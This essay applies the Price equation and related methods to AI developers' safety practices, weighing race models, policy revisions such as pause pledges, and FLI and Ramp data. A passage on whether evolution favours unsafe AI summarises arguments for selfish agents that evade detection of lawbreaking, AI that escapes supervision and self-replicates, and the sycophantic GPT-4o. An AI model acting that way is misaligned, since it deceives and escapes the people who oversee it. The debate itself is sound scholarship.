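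Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also added sections on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, kept all of these sections. In announcing Version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and to increase transparency and accountability. A score for transparency could therefore have risen on the same day that a score for willingness to pause fell.

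In the same week, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms. A developer can keep one costly practice while abandoning another, so a single number for "safety" would hide most of what happened that week.

OpenAI had already made some of its requirements depend on what rivals do. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promises to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. The clause concerns safeguards in general and doesn't mention pausing.

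The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Anthropic's own history of its policy clearly shows the change, while the claims about Google DeepMind and Meta rest on the institute's judgement.

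The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing in 2026, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But the companies would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

Other revisions made policies stricter. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta added detail on how it identifies risks, and Anthropic committed to third-party audits. In May, OpenAI published a framework that explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

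Then in August OpenAI paused some of its training, even though it had weakened its promise to pause. It also tightened network access and permissions across its research systems and began another rewrite of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Promises and practices are different traits, and an analyst who scored only policy documents would have missed the pause and recorded only the weakened promise.

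Pledges also differ more in kind than in amount, so it is hard to say how many points a conditional pledge deserves if an unconditional one gets 10. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, derives a version of the equation for categories, which tracks the share of the population in each one. An analyst could use it to report what share of AI use comes from developers with an unconditional pledge, a conditional pledge or no pledge, without assigning points.

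### Copying

When one developer adopts another's practice, the adopter's models change, so the copying counts as transmission in the Price equation. If the units were practices instead of models, every new adopter would add to a practice's growth, and the copying would count as selection.

Copying can spread a practice to companies that would never have chosen it. GovAI observes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. By the time Anthropic loosened its pledge, legislators had made parts of the approach mandatory for other companies. Copying can also spread weaker commitments, since a company has less reason to keep its promises unconditional when it sees rivals make theirs conditional.

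### The Chicago model of a race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models why companies might adjust to each other in this way. In the model, several firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks.

Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down, which makes it less likely to be first. The firms believe that being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe would hurt all of them, whoever caused it.

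With more firms in the race, each one spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Dividing the same total resources among more firms therefore brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, building AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win.

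Whether extra resources raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on the same critical number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation. With few firms, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed, but with many firms it raises that risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms and reduce it in one with many.

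Safety falls in this model because each firm changes how it spends its own money, not because careful firms lose customers, so the fall belongs to the transmission term. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that companies with rigorous safety procedures will be slower and may be outcompeted, which is a claim about selection. But one of its main examples fits the Chicago model better. As imports took a growing share of American car sales in the 1960s, Ford set out to design and produce a new car in only 25 months, and its president liked to say that "Safety doesn't sell." Ford changed its own practice in response to rivals, which can happen even if no careful carmaker loses market share.

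In the model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In explaining why Anthropic dropped its pledge, the executive said competitors were "blazing ahead", which implies that this hadn't happened. Perhaps the pledge was never convincing enough, or perhaps real developers don't respond as the firms in the model do. We can't tell which from the model, because its results follow from its assumptions and not from data on developers.

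In a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing can remain an equilibrium, where neither firm gains by changing course alone, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds that restraint is harder to sustain in this setting when firms can hide what they have built, which would explain why companies attach verification to their offers to pause.

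### Developers that enter or leave

The Chicago model takes the number of firms as given, but in a real industry it changes. The simple Price equation can account for exits. A developer that shuts down has a growth factor of zero, and its exit counts as selection. But a new developer's growth factor is undefined, because it has no size at the start of the year to divide by.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, solved this by allowing any pattern of links between the starting and final populations, including none. Frank gives a simpler version. If newcomers make up a fraction p of the final population, then:

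change in mean z = (1 − p) × (change given by the usual equation) + p × (newcomers' mean − old mean)

The usual equation here covers only the developers that were present at the start. To see how this works, take four developers with one model each, again with invented numbers:

| Developer | Use at start | Score at start | Use at end | Score at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 8 | 60 | 8.5 |
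| B | 40 | 5 | 60 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 0 | – |
| D | – | – | 30 | 3 |

The average falls from 6.2 to 6.0. D has 30 of the final 150 units, so p is 0.2. Among the original three, selection adds 0.30 and A's improvement adds 0.25, so without D the average would have risen to 6.75. Multiplied by 1 − p, or 0.8, these contributions become 0.24 and 0.20. D's arrival contributes 0.2 × (3 − 6.2), or −0.64, which brings the total change to −0.20.

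Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's own equation treats the start and end of the year symmetrically. Selection is the covariance, across the starting population, between the score and the number of links to the final population. As *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) sets out, the equation subtracts from this the covariance, across the final population, between the score and the number of links back to the starting population. Here each unit of A's and B's final use has one link back, and D's units have none. If we divide the numbers of links by their averages, selection is 0.30, transmission is 0.25 and the effect of entry is −0.75.

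The total is still −0.20, but D's effect grows from −0.64 to −0.75. Frank's version compares D with the whole industry at the start of the year, when the average was 6.2. The full version compares D with A and B at the end of the year, when their average was 6.75. Both comparisons are legitimate, so anyone who reports how much newcomers lowered average safety should say which one they used.

A dataset can also add a company that was already in the market. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index includes Mistral, which had no grade in the previous edition and came last in this one. Adding Mistral lowers the index's average score, even though the company was already selling models.

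When the units are models, new ones appear routinely. If an analyst treats every release as a new entrant instead of a descendant of the model it replaces, most of the change in average safety may move from the transmission term to the entry term. Frank notes that the assignment of descendants to ancestors can be arbitrary, and that a descendant with several ancestors can be shared among them. A release that replaces two older models could therefore count partly as a descendant of each.

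### How economists split productivity growth

Economists face the same accounting problem when they ask why an industry becomes more productive. Existing firms may improve, production may shift to firms that were already better, or new firms may replace old ones. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, use a split into five parts, which we can apply to the four developers above:

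| Part | What it measures | Contribution in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Within | Survivors' own changes, weighted by starting share | +0.25 |
| Between | Survivors' changes in share, at their starting scores | −0.18 |
| Cross | Survivors' changes in share times their changes in score | −0.05 |
| Exit | Loss of developers below or above the old average | +0.42 |
| Entry | Arrival of developers below or above the old average | −0.64 |

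The between and exit parts add up to the selection effect in Frank's version, 0.24, and the within and cross parts add up to its transmission effect, 0.20. Unlike the Price equation, the economists' split shows that selection was positive only because C closed, since the safer of the surviving companies lost share.

For American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan attributed 48% of productivity growth to change within plants, −8% to shifts between them, 34% to the cross part and 26% to entry and exit together. The within-plant and cross parts, 82% in total, correspond to transmission in the Price equation. Their alternative method weights by the average of starting and final shares, so it has no cross part. It gives 65% within plants, 10% between them and 25% from entry and exit. The sign of the shift between plants therefore depends on how the cross part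 is assigned. Frank derives a version of the Price equation that moves this part from transmission to selection, so estimates for AI developers could change sign in the same way.

The shares also differ between industries. In a 2006 study of American retailing, the same three economists found that new shops replacing less productive ones accounted for nearly all the growth in labour productivity during the 1990s. Many of the new shops belonged to existing national chains. Similarly, a new model from an existing developer is an entrant if we count models but not if we count companies.

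Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, measure the effect of entry by comparing entrants with surviving firms at the end of the period. In our example, this gives −0.75, the same as Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equation. Melitz and Polanec calculated that older methods misstated the contributions of entry and exit in Slovenian manufacturing by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive Is Innovation?*, inferred the sources of growth from the pattern of jobs gained and lost at American businesses from 1983 to 2013. They concluded that most growth came from existing firms, and that firms' improvements to their own products mattered more than the displacement of rivals' products.

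Changes inside existing firms often account for the largest part of the change in productivity, at least outside retailing. This is a reason to expect a large transmission term for AI safety too. But we can't infer its sign from the productivity results, because every firm wants to be more productive, whereas it may want to drop a costly safety practice.

### Whether evolution favours unsafe AI

The difference between selection and transmission also helps with a dispute about where competition will lead. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems vary, some spread more than others, and later systems keep features of earlier ones. These conditions are enough for natural selection, which Hendrycks expects to favour "selfish" AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

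Constraints remove options, so an agent told not to *get caught* breaking the law can do everything a strictly law-abiding agent can, and more. Companies that want to beat their rivals will adopt the agents that get results, so developers who build altruistic AI will lose to developers who don't. This would make the between-developer term negative, and also the within-developer term if one company offers both kinds of agent. Other steps in the argument concern transmission, such as companies with weaker designs copying stronger ones, and customers loosening an agent's constraints or no longer checking its work.

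In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less so when intelligent designers direct it. Engineers can partly foresee the effects of a change and can redesign a system from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small steps. Companies also borrow from each other, which mixes their lines of descent. In the Price equation, these points concern the transmission term, which foresight and copying can make large compared with the selection term.

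They also point out that breeders of domestic animals choose which individuals reproduce, and have often chosen docile ones. If buyers want obedient AI, fierce competition for their business could make AI more obedient. In the Price equation, a buyer's deliberate choice is selection like any other, so this kind of foresight could make the covariance positive rather than shrink it.

The evidence on developers is mixed. ChatGPT's users preferred the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so people can favour a trait that is bad for them. OpenAI's staff then withdrew that version, which is the sort of intervention Boudry and Friederich have in mind. But foresight can also lower safety. Anthropic's leaders explained why they were giving up their pledge to pause, and the firms in the Chicago model race even though they understand the danger. Boudry and Friederich's argument is most convincing for traits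 that customers want, such as obedience, and less reassuring about precautions that take time and mainly protect other people.

Both sides agree that if AI systems "go feral", as Boudry and Friederich put it, and reproduce without human supervision, the most dominant and power-hungry could spread at people's expense. A system's growth would then depend on how well it copied itself and kept itself running, and customers' preferences would no longer limit it.

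## Whether a between-developer term shows an effect of the developer

Suppose an analyst measures a year of AI use and finds a positive between-developer term, meaning that safer developers grew faster on average. This doesn't establish that a company could win customers by becoming safer. The Price equation holds for any numbers, so it can show that safety and growth went together, but not why.

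Biologists have argued for decades about how to infer a cause from such a covariance. The main alternative to Price's split is *contextual analysis*, a regression of a unit's growth on its own trait and on the average trait of its group. Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, recounts that Heisler and Damuth borrowed it from the social sciences in 1987 to fix a flaw in Price's between-group term. For AI, contextual analysis would compare models with the same practice across different developers, and models with different practices within the same developer.

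### When only the model's own safety matters

Take developers A and B again, with 100 units of use each, of which 80% are safe at A and 20% at B. This time customers reward each safe model for its own safety and don't care who made it:

w = 1 + 0.1z

Safe units grow by a factor of 1.1 at both developers, and unsafe units don't grow. A grows by a factor of 1.08 and B by 1.02, because A has more safe units. The between-developer term is therefore 0.03 × 0.3, or 0.009, and the within-developer term is 0.1 × 0.16, or 0.016. The between-developer term is more than a third of the total selection, although any unit would grow just as fast at the other developer.

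Contextual analysis avoids this mistake. Safe units grew equally at A and B, and so did unsafe ones, so the slope on the developer's average is zero and the analysis attributes the whole 0.025 to the model's own practice.

The biologist George Williams drew the same distinction in 1966 by contrasting a fleet herd of deer with a herd of fleet deer. If each deer escapes predators because of its own speed, the herd does well only as a side effect. Philosophers of biology call such a side effect a *cross-level by-product*.

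*Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat, 2024) repeats an extreme case from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Each group contains people of a single height, and taller people have more children. Price's split puts all the selection between groups, even though nobody's height affects anybody else.

If one AI developer applied a practice to all of its models and the other applied it to none, contextual analysis couldn't separate the effect of a model's own score from the effect of its developer's average, because the two numbers would always be the same. Separating them requires at least one developer that offers models both with and without the practice.

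### When a developer's total size is fixed

Contextual analysis has a problem case of its own. Suppose customers want more AI than the developers can supply, and neither developer can add computing power during the year. Total use at each stays at 100, and models can grow only at the expense of the same developer's other models. If safe models lose out in that competition, the rule could be:

w = 1 − 0.1(z − Z)

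Safe units then have a growth factor of 0.98 at A and 0.92 at B, and unsafe units have a growth factor of 1.08 at A and 1.02 at B. The between-developer term is zero because neither company grew, and the within-developer term is −0.016.

Safe models did better at A than at B. In contextual analysis, this appears as an effect of +0.009 for A's higher average, against −0.025 for the practice itself. Safe models did better at A because most of their competitors for A's chips were also safe, so they faced less competition from unsafe models, which have the advantage. The difference did not come from A's record attracting anyone.

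Biologists call this situation *soft selection*, and most think it involves no group selection. Okasha compared three ways of splitting selection in *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004) and found none wholly satisfactory. One detects group selection even when individuals' fitness depends only on their own traits, and the other two detect it even when all groups do equally well.

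### The main example, split both ways

In the main example, the practice slows a model's growth but improves the whole developer's reputation. The table compares it with the two problem cases:

| Growth rule | Price: between developers | Price: within developers | Contextual: developer's average | Contextual: model's own practice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.1z | +0.009 | +0.016 | 0 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
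| 1 − 0.1(z − Z) | 0 | −0.016 | +0.009 | −0.025 | −0.016 |
| 1 + 0.6Z − 0.1z (main example) | +0.045 | −0.016 | +0.054 | −0.025 | +0.029 |

In every row, the two methods give the same total but place 0.009 in different terms. This amount is the model's own gain or loss from the practice, 0.1, times the variance between developers, 0.09. A has more safe units than B, so part of the practice's effect on each model also appears as a difference between the developers. Price's split includes that part in the between-developer term, while contextual analysis includes it in the model's own term.

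Price's equation divides the change into a part from use moving between companies and a part from use moving among one company's models. A regulator who wants to know whether safer companies are gaining on their rivals needs the between-company figure, 0.045. Contextual analysis tests whether a model with a given practice grows faster at a safer developer. A company that wants to know how much its reputation helps its models grow needs the contextual figure, 0.054, provided the regression has captured the real causes.

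Adding the practice to one more model also raises the developer's average, so a manager deciding whether to do this needs a different number. The *neighbour approach*, the third method in Okasha's comparison, provides it by using the average of the developer's other models. In the earlier case of a developer with four equally used models, this changes the slope on the model's own practice from −0.1 to +0.05, which is the net gain from making one more model safe.

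### Whether either split describes causes

Okasha later concluded that contextual analysis was preferable on balance, but that Price's split gave the better answer under soft selection. Gardner objects that contextual analysis doesn't measure group selection, because it treats the individual as the thing selected and measures success by the individual's fitness. By that standard, only Price's between-developer term concerns selection among developers.

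Frank does not see the Price equation and contextual analysis as competing methods. Contextual analysis extends the equation by putting a regression for fitness into it. This is why the totals in the table agree, but an analyst still has to decide which parts of the total to report as causes.

Clarke sets contextual analysis aside and asks how a sum that is true by definition can explain anything. His example is a hotel that goes bankrupt after a winter with little snow. Its guests are the skiers plus the non-skiers, and this split helps to explain the bankruptcy because the lack of snow kept skiers away but didn't affect the non-skiers, most of whom had come for a conference. Splitting the guests into blond people whose names begin with K and everyone else would be just as accurate but wouldn't help to explain the bankruptcy.

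By this test, Price's split is useful for questions about reputation. If we remove the reputational benefit from the main example, the between-developer term falls from 0.045 to −0.009 and the within-developer term stays at −0.016. The split is less useful for questions about the practice's growth penalty, which affects both terms.

Bourrat's 2024 paper shows that changing a single unit usually changes both terms too. In one example, the members of one group score 1 and 2, and the members of the other score 2 and 3. Growth rises with score at a slope of 0.5, both within each group and between the groups. Lowering one member of the higher-scoring group from 2 to 1, without changing its growth, halves the slope inside that group and doubles the slope between groups. In a similar example, the same change raises the slope on the group average in contextual analysis from 0.25 to 0.85.

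Bourrat concludes that neither method measures levels of selection that can vary independently. This matters in AI when an auditor corrects one model's score. If there are only a few models to compare, one scoring error could greatly change the apparent advantage of being a safe developer.

Thies and Watson (2021), in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, argue that neither method is right in general, because each one assumes a different mechanism. We can write the growth rule in the main example in two ways:

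w = 1 − 0.1z + 0.6Z

w = 1 − 0.1(z − Z) + 0.5Z

In the version that matches contextual analysis, the practice reduces a model's growth by the same amount whichever developer it belongs to, while in the version that matches Price's split, it makes a model less competitive against its developer's other models. Both versions predict the same growth for every unit, so data on use can't distinguish between them.

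An experiment could help show whether contextual analysis or Price's split better describes a case. Thies and Watson give the example of water striders, insects whose aggressive males get more matings but drive females away from their patch of water. Researchers could stop the females from leaving. If a male's success then no longer depended on how aggressive the other males on the patch were, contextual analysis would be the better description. If it still depended on them, because the males were competing for the same females, Price's split would be better. Thies and Watson add that some cases may fit neither.

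For AI, the equivalent would be to hide developers' names from customers, which would remove the effect of reputation. If a model's growth then depended only on its own practice, that would favour contextual analysis. If it also depended on the practices of the developer's other models, because those models share the same chips, that would favour Price's split.

Bourrat (2016) rejects both methods for soft selection. A between-group term of zero may come from two opposite effects cancelling out. Contextual analysis implies that identical individuals do equally well in any two groups with the same average, but this can fail if the groups have different mixes of members. In Bourrat's example, members of the fittest type leave four offspring in one group and five in another, although the groups have the same average. Bourrat prefers a hierarchical regression, which also gives each group its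 own baseline to allow for causes that the averages don't capture.

### Van Veelen's criticism

A more basic objection applies to every regression of this kind. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that there are many equations like Price's, one for each statistical model of how fitness depends on the trait. All of them hold for any data, so the fact that an equation holds doesn't make its numbers meaningful. The researcher has to check whether the statistical model fits the data.

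Van Veelen illustrates this with two simulated populations, each with 2,500 parents at every trait score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In one, expected offspring rose linearly with the score, with a slope of 1. In the other, they rose with the square of the score, with no linear term. Fitting a straight line to each gave slopes of 0.982 and 0.984. The Price equation held exactly both times, but only the first slope described how the trait affected expected offspring. Adding a squared term to the regression recovered roughly the right coefficients in both populations.

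The same thing can happen with AI developers. Suppose a practice helps a model only to the extent that its developer applies it widely:

w = 1 + 0.5zZ

Safe units then grow by a factor of 1.4 at A and 1.1 at B, and unsafe units don't grow at either developer. The between-developer term is 0.045, as in the main example, and the within-developer term is +0.04. Contextual analysis gives a slope of 0.25 on the model's own practice and 0.25 on the developer's average.

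Neither slope describes any real model. The practice adds 0.4 to a model's growth at A and 0.1 at B, and the developer's average has no effect on the growth of unsafe models. The 0.4 can't be divided into a part due to the model and a part due to the developer, because neither adds anything without the other.

Van Veelen treats unstable slopes as a sign of a badly chosen model. If B had started with 60% safe units instead of 20%, contextual analysis would give slopes of 0.34 and 0.36 under the same growth rule. An analyst could check whether the slopes change from year to year as developers' shares of safe models change.

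Gardner's point that the equation doesn't assume a straight line still stands. Frank replies that critics confuse a general theory with models of particular cases, which need extra assumptions whatever equation they start from. Van Veelen accepts that the equation gives the right direction of change, so the dispute is over whether we can learn anything more from the slope.

A reviewer of the 2025 paper proposed a compromise in comments published alongside van Veelen's answers. Under this compromise, the terms of the Price equation would be treated as describing the data at hand, and anyone who inferred causes or made predictions from them would have to meet the usual statistical standards. Van Veelen replied that researchers who only describe their data are not doing a serious empirical study.

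Van Veelen's objection seems too harsh when applied to AI developers. It is worth knowing whether use moved towards safer companies last year, and we could find out from complete figures on use and safety, without statistical inference. But the objection does apply to anyone who uses the slopes to advise a company or to predict what will happen next year.

Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that van Veelen's version can't predict the outcome of selection either. It does describe selection better, for example when some help raises an animal's number of offspring but a lot of help lowers it. Safety testing could follow a similar pattern if some tests improved a product and further tests mainly delayed it.

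### When a better product is the real cause

A regression can fit perfectly even when the association it finds is a coincidence. Suppose safety has no effect on growth, but A has a better coding product, so all of A's models grow by 1.4 and all of B's by 1.1. The between-developer term is again 0.045, and contextual analysis also attributes 0.045 to the developer's average safety. The practice spreads only because it is more common at the developer with the better coding product, which is a form of hitchhiking that neither method can detect without data on coding.

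Statisticians call this *confounding*. Bourrat describes the same difficulty in research on schools. A pupil's results may depend on other features of the school that correlate with its average results, so a regression that includes only the average will overstate the average's effect. Giving each school its own baseline shows that the schools differ, but doesn't identify which feature is responsible.

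A regression on two developers can't adjust for the quality of the coding product, because anything that differs between them fits their growth equally well. Data on thousands of models wouldn't help, since there would still be only two developers to compare. With nine developers, an analyst could adjust for a few such differences at most, and only imprecisely.

Adjusting can also remove a real effect of safety. If good engineers join A because of its safety record and then build a better coding product, safety has helped A grow partly through that product. A regression that held product quality constant would leave out this benefit.

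Growth can also improve a company's safety, because a fast-growing company can afford more safety testing. Measuring safety at the start of the year, as the Price equation does, only partly solves this problem. Earlier growth may have paid for the testing, and companies that grew quickly last year may keep growing for the same reasons.

### Designs that could separate safety from product quality

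A developer could run a randomised trial to measure how a practice affects a model's own growth. It would randomly assign half of a group of users to a version with the practice and the other half to a version without it, under the same name and at the same price. A difference in later use would then be good evidence that the practice had an effect. The trial couldn't measure the effect of the company's reputation, because everyone in it would be using the same company's product.

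To measure reputation, researchers could offer the same model to a group of business buyers and show a randomly chosen half of them an audit of the developer's other models. If that half used the model more than the other half, a better coding product couldn't be the reason. The experiment would measure only customers' trust, not the effects of recruitment, lawsuits or government contracts.

Comparing each developer with its own past also rules out lasting differences in quality between companies as an explanation. If A's growth speeds up after it extends a practice to more models, and its rivals' growth doesn't, the practice may be the cause, but so may a better coding product that A launched in the same quarter.

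The comparison is more convincing when someone outside the company sets the adoption date. Suppose one country requires the practice a year before another does, and developers sell the same models in both. Researchers could check whether developers that had to adopt the practice gained or lost ground in the first country relative to the second. Developers that already had the practice would show what else had changed in each market. The study of trust and American banking reforms similarly used differences in timing between states.

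A sudden event can also separate the effect of reputation from the effect of quality. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States two days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. A coding product seldom improves enough in two days to explain such a jump, so the dispute is the more likely cause. But the dispute also brought Anthropic publicity and support from people who opposed the government, and download figures can't separate the effects of these from approval of its safety restrictions.

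## What data could estimate each term, with a calculation from public figures

To estimate each term, an analyst needs a safety score and a size for every unit at the start and end of a period. No public dataset has both for individual models, but two indexes provide rough figures for developers. One grades companies on safety, and the other counts the American businesses that pay each company.

### The AI Safety Index

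The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since 2024. For the latest, its staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. They sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

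Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

| | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
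| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Indicators* | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The order of the top three companies never changed, but small changes in the scores mean little. If all seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company's grade by a full letter, the company's overall score falls by 1/42, or 0.024. Anthropic's score changed by less than that between the last two editions, and OpenAI's by slightly more.

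The 2026 edition also added indicators for safety incidents and military use to the current harms domain. Two reviewers left after the Winter 2025 edition and one joined. DeepSeek gained 0.65 points in one edition and lost 0.55 in the next, but its practices probably didn't improve and then worsen that much within a year.

A stable overall score can also hide changes in individual areas. Between the last two editions, Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−, even though the reviewers criticised the company for giving up its pledge to pause.

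The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on what companies disclose, so it can't always tell poor transparency from poor practice. The trait in the calculation below is therefore closer to documented safety practice, as judged by this panel, than to safety itself.

### The Ramp AI Index

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses. In its index, Ramp counts a business as a developer's customer in a month if the business's receipts or bills show a payment for that developer's products. The index covered more than 30,000 businesses when Ramp (2025) introduced it, and more than 85,000 by the autumn of 2026, according to Ramp (2026).

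These businesses aren't typical. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) charts an official survey in which about 18% of businesses were using AI at the end of 2025. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* gives a figure of 46.6% for the same time. Part of the gap may come from the survey's wording, which the Census Bureau had recently improved, but Ramp acknowledges that its customers may be more likely than most to adopt AI.

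The sample probably favours Anthropic. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that in March 2026, 66% of venture-backed businesses paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI. Across all businesses in the sample, OpenAI was still ahead, at 35.2% to 30.6%. If such businesses are more common among Ramp's customers than in the economy as a whole, the index overstates Anthropic's share of business customers.

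The index also misses a lot of AI use. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) warns that the index leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily each business uses what it buys. The gap is probably largest for Google, because many businesses get Gemini through their Google Workspace subscription.

In January 2026, 16% of all businesses in the sample paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share a year earlier. These businesses made up about 79% of Anthropic's customers, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. The percentages for each developer therefore add up to more than the share of businesses that use AI. Dividing each developer's percentage by the sum of the percentages gives its share of paid customer relationships, in which a business that pays two developers counts twice.

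### A partition for three developers

The calculation covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from December 2025 to April 2026. It uses the Winter 2025 scores for the start of that period and the Summer 2026 scores for the end. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) gives April customer figures for Anthropic and OpenAI but not for Google, so for Google the table uses the 4.7% that Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* gives for February.

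| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying, December (%) | 16.7 | 36.8 | 4.3 | 57.8 |
| Businesses paying, April (%) | 34.4 | 32.3 | 4.7 | 71.4 |
| Share at start | 0.289 | 0.637 | 0.074 | 1 |
| Share at end | 0.482 | 0.452 | 0.066 | 1 |
| Growth factor (W) | 2.060 | 0.878 | 1.093 | 1.235 |
| Safety score at start (Z) | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 2.397 |
| Safety score at end | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 2.445 |

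The last column gives totals in the first four rows and weighted averages in the other three. The average score rose by 0.048, even though all three companies' scores fell.

For the between-developer term, the products of the two deviations and the starting share are:

- Anthropic: 0.825 × 0.273 × 0.289 = 0.065
- OpenAI: (−0.358) × (−0.087) × 0.637 = 0.020
- Google: (−0.142) × (−0.317) × 0.074 = 0.003

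The covariance is the sum, +0.088. For the rest of the equation, the products of starting share, growth and change in score are:

- Anthropic: 0.289 × 2.060 × (−0.01) = −0.006
- OpenAI: 0.637 × 0.878 × (−0.03) = −0.017
- Google: 0.074 × 1.093 × (−0.07) = −0.006

These add up to −0.028 before rounding. Dividing both totals by the mean growth of 1.235 gives +0.071 from selection between developers and −0.023 from everything else, which sum to the rise of 0.048.

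The −0.023 remainder combines the within-developer and transmission terms. Because the calculation uses one score per company, it gives no information about selection within developers. The remainder also includes any effect of the new indicators and reviewers, which could easily account for all of it.

An earlier period shows how much the remainder can vary. In July 2025, 35.1% of businesses paid OpenAI and 11.1% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025). For these two companies from July to December, using the Summer and Winter 2025 scores, selection contributes +0.04 and the remainder contributes +0.15. Most of that remainder comes from a 0.21 rise in OpenAI's score, and the Winter edition had more indicators and two more reviewers than the Summer edition.

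### Checks on the business figures

Google's missing April figure could change the size of the between-developer effect but probably not its sign. The effect would reach zero only if Google's share of businesses had risen from 4.3% to about 21% in four months. Undercounting Google by the same factor at both dates would not matter much either. If Google's true shares were ten times as high in both December and April, the effect would still be +0.054.

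Changes in Ramp's methods are a more general problem. An update described by Ramp (2025) raised Google's measured share from between 1% and 2% to about 4%. Another update came with the May 2026 figures. Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had risen 2.5 points to 41.0% and OpenAI had fallen 0.1 points to 39.5%. Those changes imply revised April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, far above the 34.4% and 32.3% published a month earlier. The revised figures would also put OpenAI ahead in April, the month when the earlier figures showed Anthropic overtaking it.

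For this reason, the main calculation stops in April. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 42.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI in June. Extending the calculation to June gives +0.077 for selection and −0.022 for the remainder. The result is similar, but some of the apparent growth comes from the new method.

Counting shared customers twice doesn't explain the result either. Suppose each business that pays both Anthropic and OpenAI counts as half a customer of each. Anthropic's share of the two companies' customers in January is then 29% instead of 35%. In Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of the businesses that use at least one of the two companies use both. If we apply that figure to April, Anthropic's share is 52% by either method. The shift towards Anthropic is therefore larger when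 shared customers are split, and the between-developer effect for these two companies rises from about 0.06 to 0.08.

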